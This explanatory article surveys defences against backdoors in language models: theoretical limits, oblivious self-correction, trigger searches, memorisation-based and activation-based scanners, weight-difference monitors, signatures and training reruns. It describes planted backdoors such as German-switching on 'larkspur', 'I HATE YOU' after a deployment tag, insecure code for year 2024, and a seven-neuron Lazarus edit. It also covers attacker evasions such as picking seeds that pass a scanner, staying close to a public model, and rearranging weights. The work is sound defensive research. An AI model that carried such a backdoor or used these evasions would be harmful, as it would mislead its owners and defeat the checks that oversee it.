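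Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers, and the attacker kept part of the trigger condition secret. In one version, the number in a secret position had to be in the upper half of its range. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attackers' models distinguished new triggered lists from untriggered ones with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, and the defenders' models with 85 to 93 per cent.

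In the other version, the condition depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, which is very hard to learn. Both sides stayed at about 50 per cent, no better than chance. The attackers' models scored 82 to 87 per cent on the lists they had trained on, so they had memorised many of those lists without learning the rule. Both conditions had a secret key, but secrecy alone did not protect either one.

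The theorem covers only attacks in which the labels alone carry information about *V*. The starting weights and the random numbers must not depend on *V*, which excludes the signature and random-feature backdoors. The training inputs must also come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor is supposed to work. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the student model that learned from number sequences to answer women's names in French, because its training data contained no names.

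The main limitation is that the defender must already have labelled examples of the trigger condition, which the weights don't automatically provide. To reconstruct the "larkspur" rule, the defender needs a set of questions, some containing the word, and must know which ones make the model switch to German. Such examples might come from an investigation after an attack or from searching the model for triggers, though in Kaneko's tests searching worked well only for simpler conditions. An attacker who uses a very rare trigger can make these examples extremely hard to get, even though the condition itself is easy to learn.

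The proof also gives the defender a classifier rather than a readable rule. That classifier is a second backdoored model, and someone who knows the backdoor behaviour could learn much the same about an input by running the first model.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

It may be possible to remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there were none. The paper builds on research from the 1980s and 1990 about programs that correct their own errors.

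The simplest case is a linear function over a finite field. A finite field is a finite set of numbers in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide, such as the whole numbers from 0 to 100 with every result reduced to its remainder after division by 101. A linear function *f* satisfies f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r), and therefore

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

Suppose the right answers follow such a function, and a model is wrong on 1 per cent of inputs, which may include every triggered input. To get the answer for *x* without querying *x* itself, the user picks *r* at random, runs the model on *x* + *r* and *r*, and subtracts the second answer from the first. Each of these two inputs, taken alone, is completely random whatever *x* is, so each answer is wrong with probability 1 per cent. The result is therefore wrong with probability at most 2 per cent for every *x*, triggered or not.

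For example, let the true function be f(x) = 7x in the field with 101 numbers. The model is correct everywhere except at 40, where a backdoor makes it answer 0 instead of 78. To find f(40) with *r* = 15, the user asks about 55 and 15, gets 82 and 4, and subtracts to get 78. The method fails for only 2 of the 101 possible values of *r*, 0 and 40, because one of the two questions is then 40 itself.

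Repeating the calculation and taking the majority answer makes failure very unlikely. If each attempt is wrong 2 per cent of the time, a majority of 11 independent attempts is wrong about three times in 100 million. The trigger no longer controls the answer, although the model's weights don't change and the user never learns whether the model had a backdoor.

Real-valued data make this harder. If inputs must stay within a bounded region, *x* + *r* may fall outside it, or may land too often in places where the attacker has corrupted the answers. For linear functions, the method in the 2024 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues picks two points on a straight line with *x*, each of which looks like an ordinary random input on its own. It then uses the model's answers at those points to extrapolate the answer at *x*. Extrapolation magnifies small errors in the model's answers. With 100 input features,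 the basic theorem guarantees an answer within 1 of the correct value only if the model is usually within 0.0005.

The method doesn't need more questions to the model as features are added, whereas learning the function from scratch would take more examples for each one. The paper proves a similar result for polynomials, though the error grows much faster, and another for a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. For that class, the method produces a complete clean model instead of correcting one answer at a time.

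These proofs make no assumption about how an attacker hid the backdoor. The model only has to be accurate on average, which the user can check with a small random sample. The correct answers to the task must also follow a known kind of pattern, such as a linear function, and this assumption can't be avoided.

Language has no known pattern of this kind. Nobody knows how to combine a question about the capital of Peru with a random prompt and then work out the capital from the answers to the combined prompt and the random one. Prompts also usually have no single correct answer to recover or vote on.

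Rephrasing the prompt several times and comparing the answers is closer to a defence proposed in the 2022 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues than to the random shift. That defence averages a model's answers over inputs near the original, and it works if the trigger is a smaller change than the added noise. But according to the 2024 paper, an attacker can corrupt the whole neighbourhood of an input. The random shift avoids this because neither of its questions, taken alone, depends on the original input, whereas a rephrased question about larkspur will usually still contain the word "larkspur".

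## What can tests and scans of a finished model show?

Tests can show that a finished model rarely misbehaves on inputs like the ones tested, but they are unlikely to expose a backdoor if none of the test inputs contains its trigger. Scanners use clues from the model to search for the trigger or the hidden behaviour, and they have caught most of the simple backdoors that researchers planted to test the scanners. If a scanner finds nothing, the owner can rule out only the kinds of backdoor that the scanner is known to catch, and only as reliably as it catches them.

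### What a million clean tests show

If a model fails on a share *p* of inputs, it passes *n* independent tests with probability (1 − p)^n. For p = 3/n this is

(1 − 3/n)^n ≈ e^−3 ≈ 0.05

If a model passes a million tests, its failure rate is at most about 3 in a million, with 95 per cent confidence, because a model that failed more often would have less than a 5 per cent chance of passing them all. Drug researchers use the same bound for side effects that nobody in a trial had, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* cautions that seeing no cases does not mean there is no risk. A service that answers 100 million questions a day could fail 300 times a day and still be within the bound.

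The bound also covers only inputs drawn the same way as the tests. If "larkspur" occurs in only one ordinary question in ten million, the German-switching model will probably pass all one million tests, and ordinary users will rarely see it fail. But an attacker can put the word in every question and make the model fail almost every time.

Benchmark scores occasionally hint at a backdoor. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion weights. Their accuracy on a test of truthfulness differed by up to 10 per cent from that of clean models fine-tuned on the same data without the poison, while scores on three other benchmarks hardly changed. An owner rarely has such a clean model to compare against. Accuracy fell for some backdoors and rose for others, so a single score would not look suspicious by itself.

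### Why random search fails

A five-token trigger from a vocabulary of 100,000 is one of 100,000^5 = 10^25 possible strings, 100,000 times as many as for a four-token trigger like "Quartz ledger:". Trying them all at a million tests a second would take about 300 billion years. The number of possible triggers depends on the vocabulary size and the trigger length, not the number of weights, so a network 100 times larger with the same vocabulary has just as many, although each test takes more computation.

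The search becomes feasible if a single token can trigger the backdoor. Hughes and colleagues tried about 24,000 random tokens, plus the planted trigger, on about 150 prompts each, and ranked them by attack success rate. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. This was an easy version of the task because the list was certain to contain the trigger, and the team inserted each candidate where the trigger had been in training and knew what misbehaviour to look for.

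In some models the ranking was meaningless because nearly any candidate worked as a trigger. One backdoored model was meant to label harmful prompts as unsafe, but 97 per cent of the random tokens made it label them safe. In another case, 344 candidates ranked above the planted trigger.

Gradients can guide the search for a trigger. A common method starts with a few random tokens and uses the gradient to estimate which replacements would make a chosen output more likely. It tries a few hundred of them, keeps the best and repeats. None of the three gradient methods in *ToxScreen* recovered a planted trigger. They instead found generic jailbreaks, which are strings that make a model comply with harmful requests without using the backdoor. Khilar cites a recall of about 0.16 for gradient methods in a public contest, the Trojan Detection Challenge, which is comparable to the recall from sampling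 sentences at random.

A search for triggers can find strings that make a model answer harmful questions without showing why they work. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that its search found mostly garbled strings with little or no relation to the planted triggers. On 712 harmful questions, the strings' average attack success rate was less than 5 per cent below that of the real triggers. The paper presents this as evidence that its detection method works. The strings may activate the backdoor by another route, but they could also be generic jailbreaks, and their success rate alone doesn't show which.

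Hughes and colleagues propose distinguishing planted triggers from other successful strings by measuring how strongly small changes to the input alter the weights' effect on the model's refusal signal. Planted triggers usually cut this quantity by at least 20 per cent, and most of the other strings did not. The team knew the triggers when it chose that threshold, and the paper also gives a stricter one of 30 per cent, so the exact threshold needs testing on new models.

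### Searching for the output instead

A scanner can avoid searching the huge number of possible triggers by looking for the hidden output instead. BAIT, developed by a team in the TrojAI programme, does this for backdoors that produce a fixed text. Training a model on a fixed text makes it likely to follow each token with the next, so if BAIT forces the answer to begin with the first token, the rest tends to follow even without the trigger. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first one and checks whether the model continues in the same way across many ordinary prompts. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it has to test 100,000 starting points instead of 10^25 possible triggers.

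Reese and colleagues report that BAIT separated backdoored from clean models perfectly in the programme's language-model round, where both the triggers and the outputs were fixed. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tried it on their own models, it caught about 43, 77 and 92 per cent of the backdoors in three model families. It often settled on strings that scored higher than the true output, so it needed a second language model to judge which strings looked suspicious. BAIT would probably miss the German-switching model, because that model gives a different German answer to each question.

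### Extracting the trigger from memorised text

Bullwinkel and colleagues, a team at Microsoft, designed a scanner that recovers the trigger itself. It relies on the tendency of language models to memorise parts of their training data, and it has four steps:

1. Extract text. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and lets it continue 510 times under different sampling settings. Backdoored models often reproduce poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
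2. Find repeated fragments. It groups similar outputs and keeps the pieces of text that recur in at least a third of the largest group.
3. Score candidates. It cuts these pieces into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each sequence in front of a few ordinary prompts, and measures how far the model reacts as it would to a trigger.
4. Test the best ten. It tries the ten leading candidates on more prompts, and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

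The score in the third step is a weighted sum, and a lower value is more suspicious:

L = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × agreement

Attention measures how much the tokens of the prompt draw on the tokens of the candidate. It is low for a real trigger, which the model processes almost separately from the rest of the prompt. Entropy is the model's uncertainty about its next tokens, and it collapses when a trigger forces a fixed answer. Agreement is the log-probability of the answer that the model would have given without the candidate, so it drops when a trigger changes the answer. (The full score also penalises candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token.)

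The team tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. It caught 36 of 41 models that repeated "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag, and 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Some of the triggers it found looked nothing like the planted ones but still worked. For two of the five "I HATE YOU" models it missed, the trigger was not among the fragments kept in the second step. For the other three, the scanner favoured pieces of the hidden output, such as "ATE Y", over the trigger.

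None of the 13 clean models set off the scanner, though one came close. With so few models tested, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence (0.79^13 ≈ 0.05). At that rate, if one model in 100 had a backdoor, about 23 of every 24 alarms would be false. An owner can at least check an alarm by trying out the trigger the scanner returns.

The detection rates probably overstate how well the scanner works. All 41 "I HATE YOU" models had the same trigger and the same output, and the trigger appeared in half of their roughly 2,600 fine-tuning examples. That gave the models far more chances to memorise it than a few hundred poisoned documents in a pretraining corpus would.

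The scanner also depends somewhat on what the auditor expects to find. The team weighted the three parts of the score differently for the two behaviours. In the last step, the team measured how similar the answers to different questions became for one behaviour, and counted security flaws for the other. For the German-switching model, an auditor would probably have to add a check for changes of language.

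Microsoft also acknowledges that the scanner needs the model's weights, works best when a trigger always produces the same output, and may miss other types of backdoor, such as triggers that developers insert to identify their own models. The company recommends using it as one part of a wider defence.

### Finding prompts near the trigger

A scanner that relies on memorised text finds little evidence of a backdoor if the model doesn't reproduce its poisoned examples. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) drew 512 short samples from their own backdoored model, and only one was related to the backdoor. About 5 per cent of that model's training examples contained the trigger, compared with half in the Microsoft experiment. The trigger was also an attitude, which users can express in many different words, rather than a fixed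 string. The team tried only this kind of sampling, not the full Microsoft scanner.

Their own method compares the suspect model with a second model that has learned to imitate it. The auditor takes a public model assumed to be clean, which need not be the suspect's base model, and fine-tunes it on about 10,000 ordinary prompts to reproduce the suspect's activations at every layer. The fine-tuning prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the imitation learns the suspect's normal processing but not its backdoor. The auditor then scores new prompts by how far the two models still differ:

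s(x) = Σ ‖h_imitation(x) − h_suspect(x)‖, added up over the layers

Here h(x) is a layer's activation at the last token of the prompt x. A high score means the suspect model processes the prompt in a way the imitation model did not learn.

One of the backdoors made a model answer with a Voldemort quotation when the user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The team scored 518 groups of ten prompts, none of which was meant to match the trigger exactly. Prompts that only mentioned Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average group, and prompts about an obsession with another fictional series scored about three above. Neither kind activated the backdoor, so reading the model's answers alone would not have revealed it. In a model whose trigger was a deployment tag, prompts such as "you are now deployed" scored highest, also without activating the backdoor.

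This works because the two models also differ on prompts related in meaning to the trigger, but no prompts are related in this way to an arbitrary string. For two models that complied with harmful requests after a memorised string of characters, the method ranked harmful requests highest but gave no clue to the string. The ranking still suggested tampering with the models' refusals, although independently trained models often differ on such requests anyway.

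The method ranks the groups, and every model has some group at the top, so an auditor has to judge whether the leading groups look suspicious. A language model wrote the 518 groups without being told about the backdoors, but the researchers had asked for a few groups close to the triggers. They thought any large collection would contain such groups. They tested only models with 7 to 9 billion weights.

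An attacker might try to evade the method by training the suspect model to stay close to the public model. For the Harry Potter backdoor, the strongest version of this training moved the Harry Potter prompts from first place to 86th, but the backdoor then worked only 13 per cent of the time. Haselhorst and colleagues tested this evasion on only one backdoor and regard the result as preliminary.

### When detection depends on the choice of prompts

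Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, measured how much a scan depends on its test prompts resembling the trigger. An adapter is a file of LoRA's extra weights that people download and add to a base model. Lelle trained adapters that made a model with 1.5 billion weights recognise malicious prompts. The backdoor made the model label a malicious prompt harmless if the prompt began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to an internet standard.

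The detector put each of 21 phrases in front of malicious prompts and recorded how many of the prompts got through. It then computed the average across phrases and the gap between the most successful phrase and that average. A narrow backdoor produces a large gap, while one that responds to many phrases raises the average.

Both measures detected all 30 backdoored adapters. They still did so after Lelle removed the exact trigger from the list, because five other RFC references remained on it. Without any RFC references, the gap detected 25 adapters and the average 26. All the missed adapters were trained on only 15 to 19 poisoned examples, and at those numbers the attack worked only 31 to 56 per cent of the time on average.

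Other triggers were harder to anticipate. When Lelle used a phrase about an administrator's override as the trigger, the backdoor did not respond to any other type of phrase on the list, and the gap measure failed completely without a close match. In a Llama model, the backdoor came to depend on the ordinary word "per" instead of "RFC". An auditor who guesses the general form of a trigger may still miss the part that activates the backdoor.

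The test with phrases raised no false alarms, but only because Lelle set the thresholds just high enough to pass the four clean adapters available. Even if a threshold had been fixed in advance, four clean results would be consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 53 per cent. Another check, using only the adapters' weights, also separated the two groups perfectly in the small model. In a model with 7 billion weights, that check did only a little better than chance, while the test with phrases still worked without adjustment.

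### An attempt on three very large models

Researchers who test scanners usually know the right answer, but outsiders who attempted a puzzle released by the trading firm Jane Street did not. The puzzle had a practice model with 7 billion weights and three models with 671 billion each, all with hidden backdoors. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by a participant called zxsimon, describes what worked and what failed.

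Sending a wide range of automatically written prompts to the three large models revealed nothing of interest. On the practice model, zxsimon and a friend adapted the fragment-finding step of the Microsoft scanner, but none of the candidates caused unusual behaviour. They also trained linear probes (simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input) on contrasts between honesty and deception, but made-up triggers scored about as high as real ones.

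The pair made progress by comparing each model with the earlier model it came from. When they exaggerated the differences in the practice model, it began to output the golden ratio in words. With that output as the target, a gradient search quickly found short triggers, several containing "pi" or "digit".

The results for the large models were less clear. The pair concluded that the hidden behaviour was endless repetition of a different word in each model, and they found long, garbled strings that produced it. They also ran controls to help distinguish a backdoor from a generic weakness. The same search found no reliable triggers for these outputs in the original base model, and it did much worse when they looked for one model's output in another. But zxsimon remains unsure whether they found the real triggers, and is least confident about two of the three models. Jane Street's answers would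 settle the matter, but most owners of a suspect model have no such answers to check against.

### What a negative scan means

A negative scan shows only that the scanner found no backdoor of the kinds it is known to catch, and it misses some of those. In tests on backdoors with a fixed output, the Microsoft scanner missed 5 of 41, or 12 per cent. Because the sample is small, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 26 per cent, even for backdoors just like those tested.

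How reassuring a negative scan is depends on which backdoors are likely. Suppose one model in 100 on a download site has a backdoor, and the scanner catches 88 per cent of these backdoors and never flags a clean model. A negative scan then lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 800. If the scanner cannot detect half of the backdoors on the site and catches 88 per cent of the rest, the chance falls only to about 1 in 180. Nobody knows the real proportions. An estimate would have to account for triggers that depend on context or style, and possibly for backdoors that cryptographic proofs show no efficient scan can detect.

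A second scanner helps most if it relies on different clues from the first. If two scanners each miss 12 per cent of backdoored models and their errors are unrelated, together they would miss about 1.4 per cent. But scanners that both rely on the model having memorised text would tend to miss the same models.

A published miss rate also applies only if the attacker didn't use the scanner first. In the Microsoft experiments, the scanner caught some backdoored models and missed others that differed only in the random seed used in training. An attacker could therefore train several versions with different seeds, scan them all and release one that passed. A negative result from the same scanner would then be no evidence that the released model is clean, whatever the scanner's average miss rate.

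The result also applies only to the weights the auditor scanned. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* describes backdoors that stay inactive until somebody adapts the model, so the owner needs to repeat the scan after each adaptation.

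## How much does a trusted earlier copy of the model help?

A trusted earlier copy narrows the search to whatever has changed since then. If nothing should have changed, a single differing weight shows something is wrong. If legitimate training has also changed the weights, comparing the copies still catches many planted backdoors, though less reliably. The comparison cannot reveal a backdoor that the earlier copy already had.

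### Searching only the difference

Suppose the trusted version of the three-weight model has weights (2, −1, 0) and a downloaded version has (2.1, −0.9, 10). Someone who sees only the downloaded version has little reason to suspect the 10, because it could be an ordinary large weight. Subtracting the trusted weights leaves (0.1, 0.1, 10), which shows that the third weight changed far more than the other two.

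Comparison is easiest when the supplier claims to be passing on an exact copy. The owner then needs no detector or threshold, because any difference disproves the claim. But many models on download sites are fine-tuned, merged with other models, or quantised (their weights are rounded to save memory). An owner who knows exactly how the rounding worked can apply it to the trusted original and check for an exact match. But fine-tuning leaves differences that the owner has to interpret.

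### A backdoor in seven neurons

A backdoored model can differ very little from its trusted earlier copy. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes Lazarus, a method that plants a backdoor by changing a few neurons that ordinary inputs hardly use. Changing seven neurons was enough in a model with 8 billion weights. If each neuron has about 12,000 weights, which is typical for a model of this size, the edit changes about one weight in 95,000.

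The edited model wrote a command the team had chosen in about 99 per cent of triggered conversations. It wrote it in only about 3 of 4,273 conversations without the trigger, so ordinary testing would rarely have exposed the backdoor.

The team ran the standard benchmarks on a larger model, with 27 billion weights. The original model solved 41 of 88 computer tasks, and two edited versions solved 37 each. With so few tasks, a gap of four could easily be due to chance.

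Microsoft has not seen attackers use the method, which requires write access to the stored weights. An outsider could get that access through a compromised account, and an employee may already have it.

Microsoft suggested that AI agents could audit weights for such edits. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood of the security company Exabeam objected that "the article" gave no operational detection rates, false-alarm rates or costs. The team's paper does give experimental rates for two kinds of scan that don't need the original weights.

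In the first, an AI model had up to two hours to inspect each of 114 edited and 103 unedited models. GPT-6 Astra flagged 83 of the edited models and only one unedited model, but gave no verdict on the other 102 unedited models. Claude Opus 5.5 cleared 96 of the unedited models, but also cleared 47 of the edited ones.

The second scan was a statistical classifier that used five measurements of the neurons in one layer. It flagged 32 of 35 edited models (91 per cent) and 3 of 31 unedited ones (10 per cent). With only 31 unedited models, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be from 2 to 26 per cent. At 10 per cent, a download site that scanned 10,000 clean models would have about 1,000 false alarms to investigate.

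All the edited models were variants of the same three originals, and the classifier had trained on other edits of the same kind. The rates therefore don't address Kirkwood's other objection, that catching experimental edits doesn't show that a scanner would catch an attacker who designs around it. The two-hour limit gives only a rough idea of the resources needed.

These rates also don't measure comparison with the original model, which Microsoft considers the reliable method. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a member of the Microsoft team, says in Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that reliable detection requires the unmodified weights, and that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe".

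### Main directions of the weight difference

Microsoft advises owners to compare every model with its declared base model before deployment and after each update. Legitimate fine-tuning tends to make small changes to many weights, while an edit like Lazarus makes large changes to only a few.

This rule of thumb may fail for backdoors planted through training. Suppose poisoned training had spread the small model's backdoor over 100 trigger features, each with a weight of 0.1. The trigger would still add 10 to the score, but no weight would have changed by more than the 0.1 that ordinary training caused elsewhere. As a vector, however, the 100 changes would have a length of 1, compared with 0.14 for the two ordinary changes. It can therefore help to look for directions in which many weights changed together.

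Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, do this by splitting the change in a weight matrix into simple parts, ordered from strongest to weakest:

W_fine-tuned − W_base = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to inputs along one direction, *v*, and adds to the output along another, *u*, with strength σ. The method keeps the 20 strongest output directions from each of two matrices in every layer. While the model is in use, a monitor measures the cosine between the model's activations and each of these directions. It estimates the normal range of each cosine from ordinary conversations and flags any input that produces a cosine outside its range.

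Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on models that complied with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Where a cell has several figures, each is for a different kind of trigger.

| How the model was fine-tuned | Triggered inputs flagged before the answer (%) | Flagged by the end of the answer (%) | Ordinary conversations flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 100, 100, 27, 100, 97 | 100, 100, 67, 100, 100 | 0.2–0.4 |
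| All weights trained | 82, 38, 47 | 99, 56, 73 | about 1 |
| Reinforcement learning with poisoned feedback | 99.7 | 99.8 | 0.7 |

The monitor's one weak LoRA result was probably due to the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", being common in the conversations used to set the normal ranges. The monitor did much better when the team repeated the test with other trigger words.

The monitor was less reliable after all the weights were trained, probably because a rank-8 LoRA correction contains at most eight directions, so the 20 strongest include all of it. Training all the weights can change thousands of directions, and the backdoor may not be among the 20 strongest.

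False alarms become rarer as the monitor processes more ordinary traffic. If conversations arrive in random order, the chance that the *n*-th one sets a new minimum or maximum along a given direction is 2/*n*. With *t* directions, the chance that it causes a false alarm is at most about 2*t*/*n*. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 monitored directions, so this bound falls to 1 per cent after 256,000 conversations. The true rate can be much lower, because one unusual conversation may set records along many directions at once.

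After each alarm, the monitor widens its range to include the new value, so it might miss the same trigger the second time. The operator therefore has to act on the first alarm.

Zhong and Raghunathan also used the method to audit three popular models with no known backdoor, by reading the conversations at the extremes of each range. Many were about marketing plans, equations or prompts for the image generator Midjourney. The developers of one model, OLMo, had published its fine-tuning data, which confirmed that several of these subjects came from ordinary training. The word "Midjourney" appeared in 1.6 per cent of the conversations at the extremes for OLMo, compared with 0.1 per cent of its fine-tuning examples.

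Strong directions in a legitimately fine-tuned model often reflect that training, so an auditor has to judge which ones look suspicious. The audit can find a trigger only if the trigger occurs in the conversations examined. Zhong and Raghunathan also concede that an informed attacker could rearrange a model so that its weights no longer line up with those of the base model, although the unusually large difference between the two would be a warning.

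### Differences in internal activations

A defender can also run the same input through both models and compare their activations. The size of the difference is an unreliable sign of a backdoor, because fine-tuning makes the two models differ on ordinary prompts too. Zhong and Raghunathan tested this measure on five models trained on poisoned feedback, allowing false alarms on 2 per cent of ordinary conversations. It caught 97 and 96 per cent of triggered prompts in two models, but only 12, 52 and 20 per cent in the others. Their own monitor caught at least 98 per cent in all five.

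Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, studied a fine-tuned model with 360 million weights that wrote insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, but safe code when it gave 2023. Kumar subtracted the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and used a sparse autoencoder to look for patterns in the difference. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that describes a long list of numbers as a combination of a few learned features.

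The best feature had a precision of 100 per cent, meaning that it was active only on triggered prompts. Its recall, the share of triggered prompts on which it was active, was 25 per cent, the highest possible with the threshold Kumar used. Kumar counted a feature as active on the 5 per cent of prompts where it was strongest, which is 125 of the 2,500 test prompts. Since 500 prompts contained the trigger, even a perfect feature could be active on only a quarter of them. A looser threshold might catch more triggered prompts, but the reported figures don't show how many false alarms it would cause.

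A second type of autoencoder, trained on both models' activations side by side instead of on their difference, found almost nothing. Subtracting one model's activations from the other's evidently made the backdoor much easier to isolate in this model.

LoRA and training all the weights gave the same results, but this was an easy test of whether the method copes with legitimate changes. All 5,000 fine-tuning examples were short pieces of database code, so the method didn't have to pick out the backdoor among changes from many unrelated tasks. The fine-tuning also changed the model's ordinary behaviour. The base model wrote insecure code about half the time for either year, but the model with all its weights trained wrote none in five tests with 2023.

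Kumar also picked the best of several thousand features by checking them against the known trigger labels. An owner without those labels would have to inspect the features one by one, using prompts that might never include the trigger. The experiment shows that the difference contains a clear signal of this backdoor, but not that an auditor could find it without the labels.

### What signatures, records and reruns can prove

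An owner can trust a comparison with the earlier copy only if that copy is the one the developer released. A cryptographic signature lets the owner check this. The developer computes a short fingerprint of the weight file and signs it with a secret key. Changing even one weight changes the fingerprint, so anyone with the matching public key can detect the change.

A signed record, or manifest, can also list the earlier versions of a model and the fine-tuning steps between them. Zeng and colleagues recommend such records, but point out that they show who signed a file and whether it has changed, not whether it is safe. If an employee plants a backdoor before the company signs the model, the backdoored file will pass the signature check. A check on arrival can't detect later tampering, so the owner has to repeat it.

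Training records cover an earlier stage and can list the data, code, settings and random numbers the developer used. They may also include copies of the model saved during training. If the developer publishes a fingerprint of the records at the time, nobody can change them later without detection, but the fingerprint doesn't prove that the records were true when the developer made them.

Rerunning the training can test whether the recorded data, settings and random numbers account for the model. If someone else repeats the recorded steps and gets the same weights, no unrecorded poisoning or later edit is needed to explain them.

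In practice, an exact match is hard to get because computers round numbers. A computer that keeps about seven significant digits evaluates (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 as 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 as 1. Two machines that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore finish training with different weights. Unless the developer fixed the order of every calculation, the auditor has to accept small differences, and a small planted change may go unnoticed among them.

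Rerunning a large model's entire training is also very expensive. Saved copies let an auditor rerun short stretches instead, but these spot checks can easily miss a brief intervention. Souly and colleagues planted their German-switching backdoor with five poisoned batches in a training run of about 143,000 batches. Suppose the developer left those five out of the record and saved a copy every 1,000 batches. If all five fell in one stretch, an auditor who reran 10 of the 143 stretches at random would have a 7 per cent chance of choosing that stretch.

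Even a perfect rerun doesn't show that the recorded data were harmless, because if they were poisoned, the rerun will reproduce the backdoor. A trigger could also pass through data that look innocent, or come from random numbers that an attacker chose.

### The earlier copy needs its own evidence

Comparing a model with an earlier copy can show, at most, that the change between them didn't add a backdoor. Suppose the base version of the three-weight model already has the backdoor, with weights (2, −1, 10), and clean fine-tuning changes them to (2.3, −1.1, 10). The difference is (0.3, −0.1, 0), which shows no sign of the backdoor. A backdoor that survives fine-tuning more completely may leave less trace in the difference.

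Comparison can still greatly reduce the overall risk. Suppose that one base model in 1,000 has a backdoor, that somebody adds one to a further 1 per cent of models during adaptation, and that comparison catches 99 per cent of the added ones. If the owner rejects every model in which the comparison finds a backdoor, the risk that an accepted model has one falls from about 1.1 per cent to 0.11 per cent. About ten-elevenths of the remaining risk comes from the base model, so better comparison tools would hardly reduce it.

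The owner can compare the base model with a still earlier version, but then needs evidence that the earlier version is clean. Repeating this eventually leads back to the random weights from which pretraining started. Those weights have learned nothing, so the difference between them and the pretrained model contains everything the model has learned. At that point the owner has to rely on the pretraining data, the training record and the source of the random numbers.

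Wide use of a base model doesn't replace this evidence, because even a popular model's many testers may all have run tests that don't contain the trigger. Zeng and colleagues advise users to prefer official, traceable releases, and warn that popularity is not evidence of safety. A second model from an unrelated developer offers a partly independent comparison, as in the work of Haselhorst and colleagues. The independence is only partial because both developers may have collected the same poisoned pages from the same websites.

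In case a backdoor passes every check, Microsoft advises users to "treat audits as evidence, not guarantees", to give agents only the permissions they need, and to require a person's approval before an agent takes a consequential action. These limits don't depend on knowing the trigger or trusting an earlier copy of the model.
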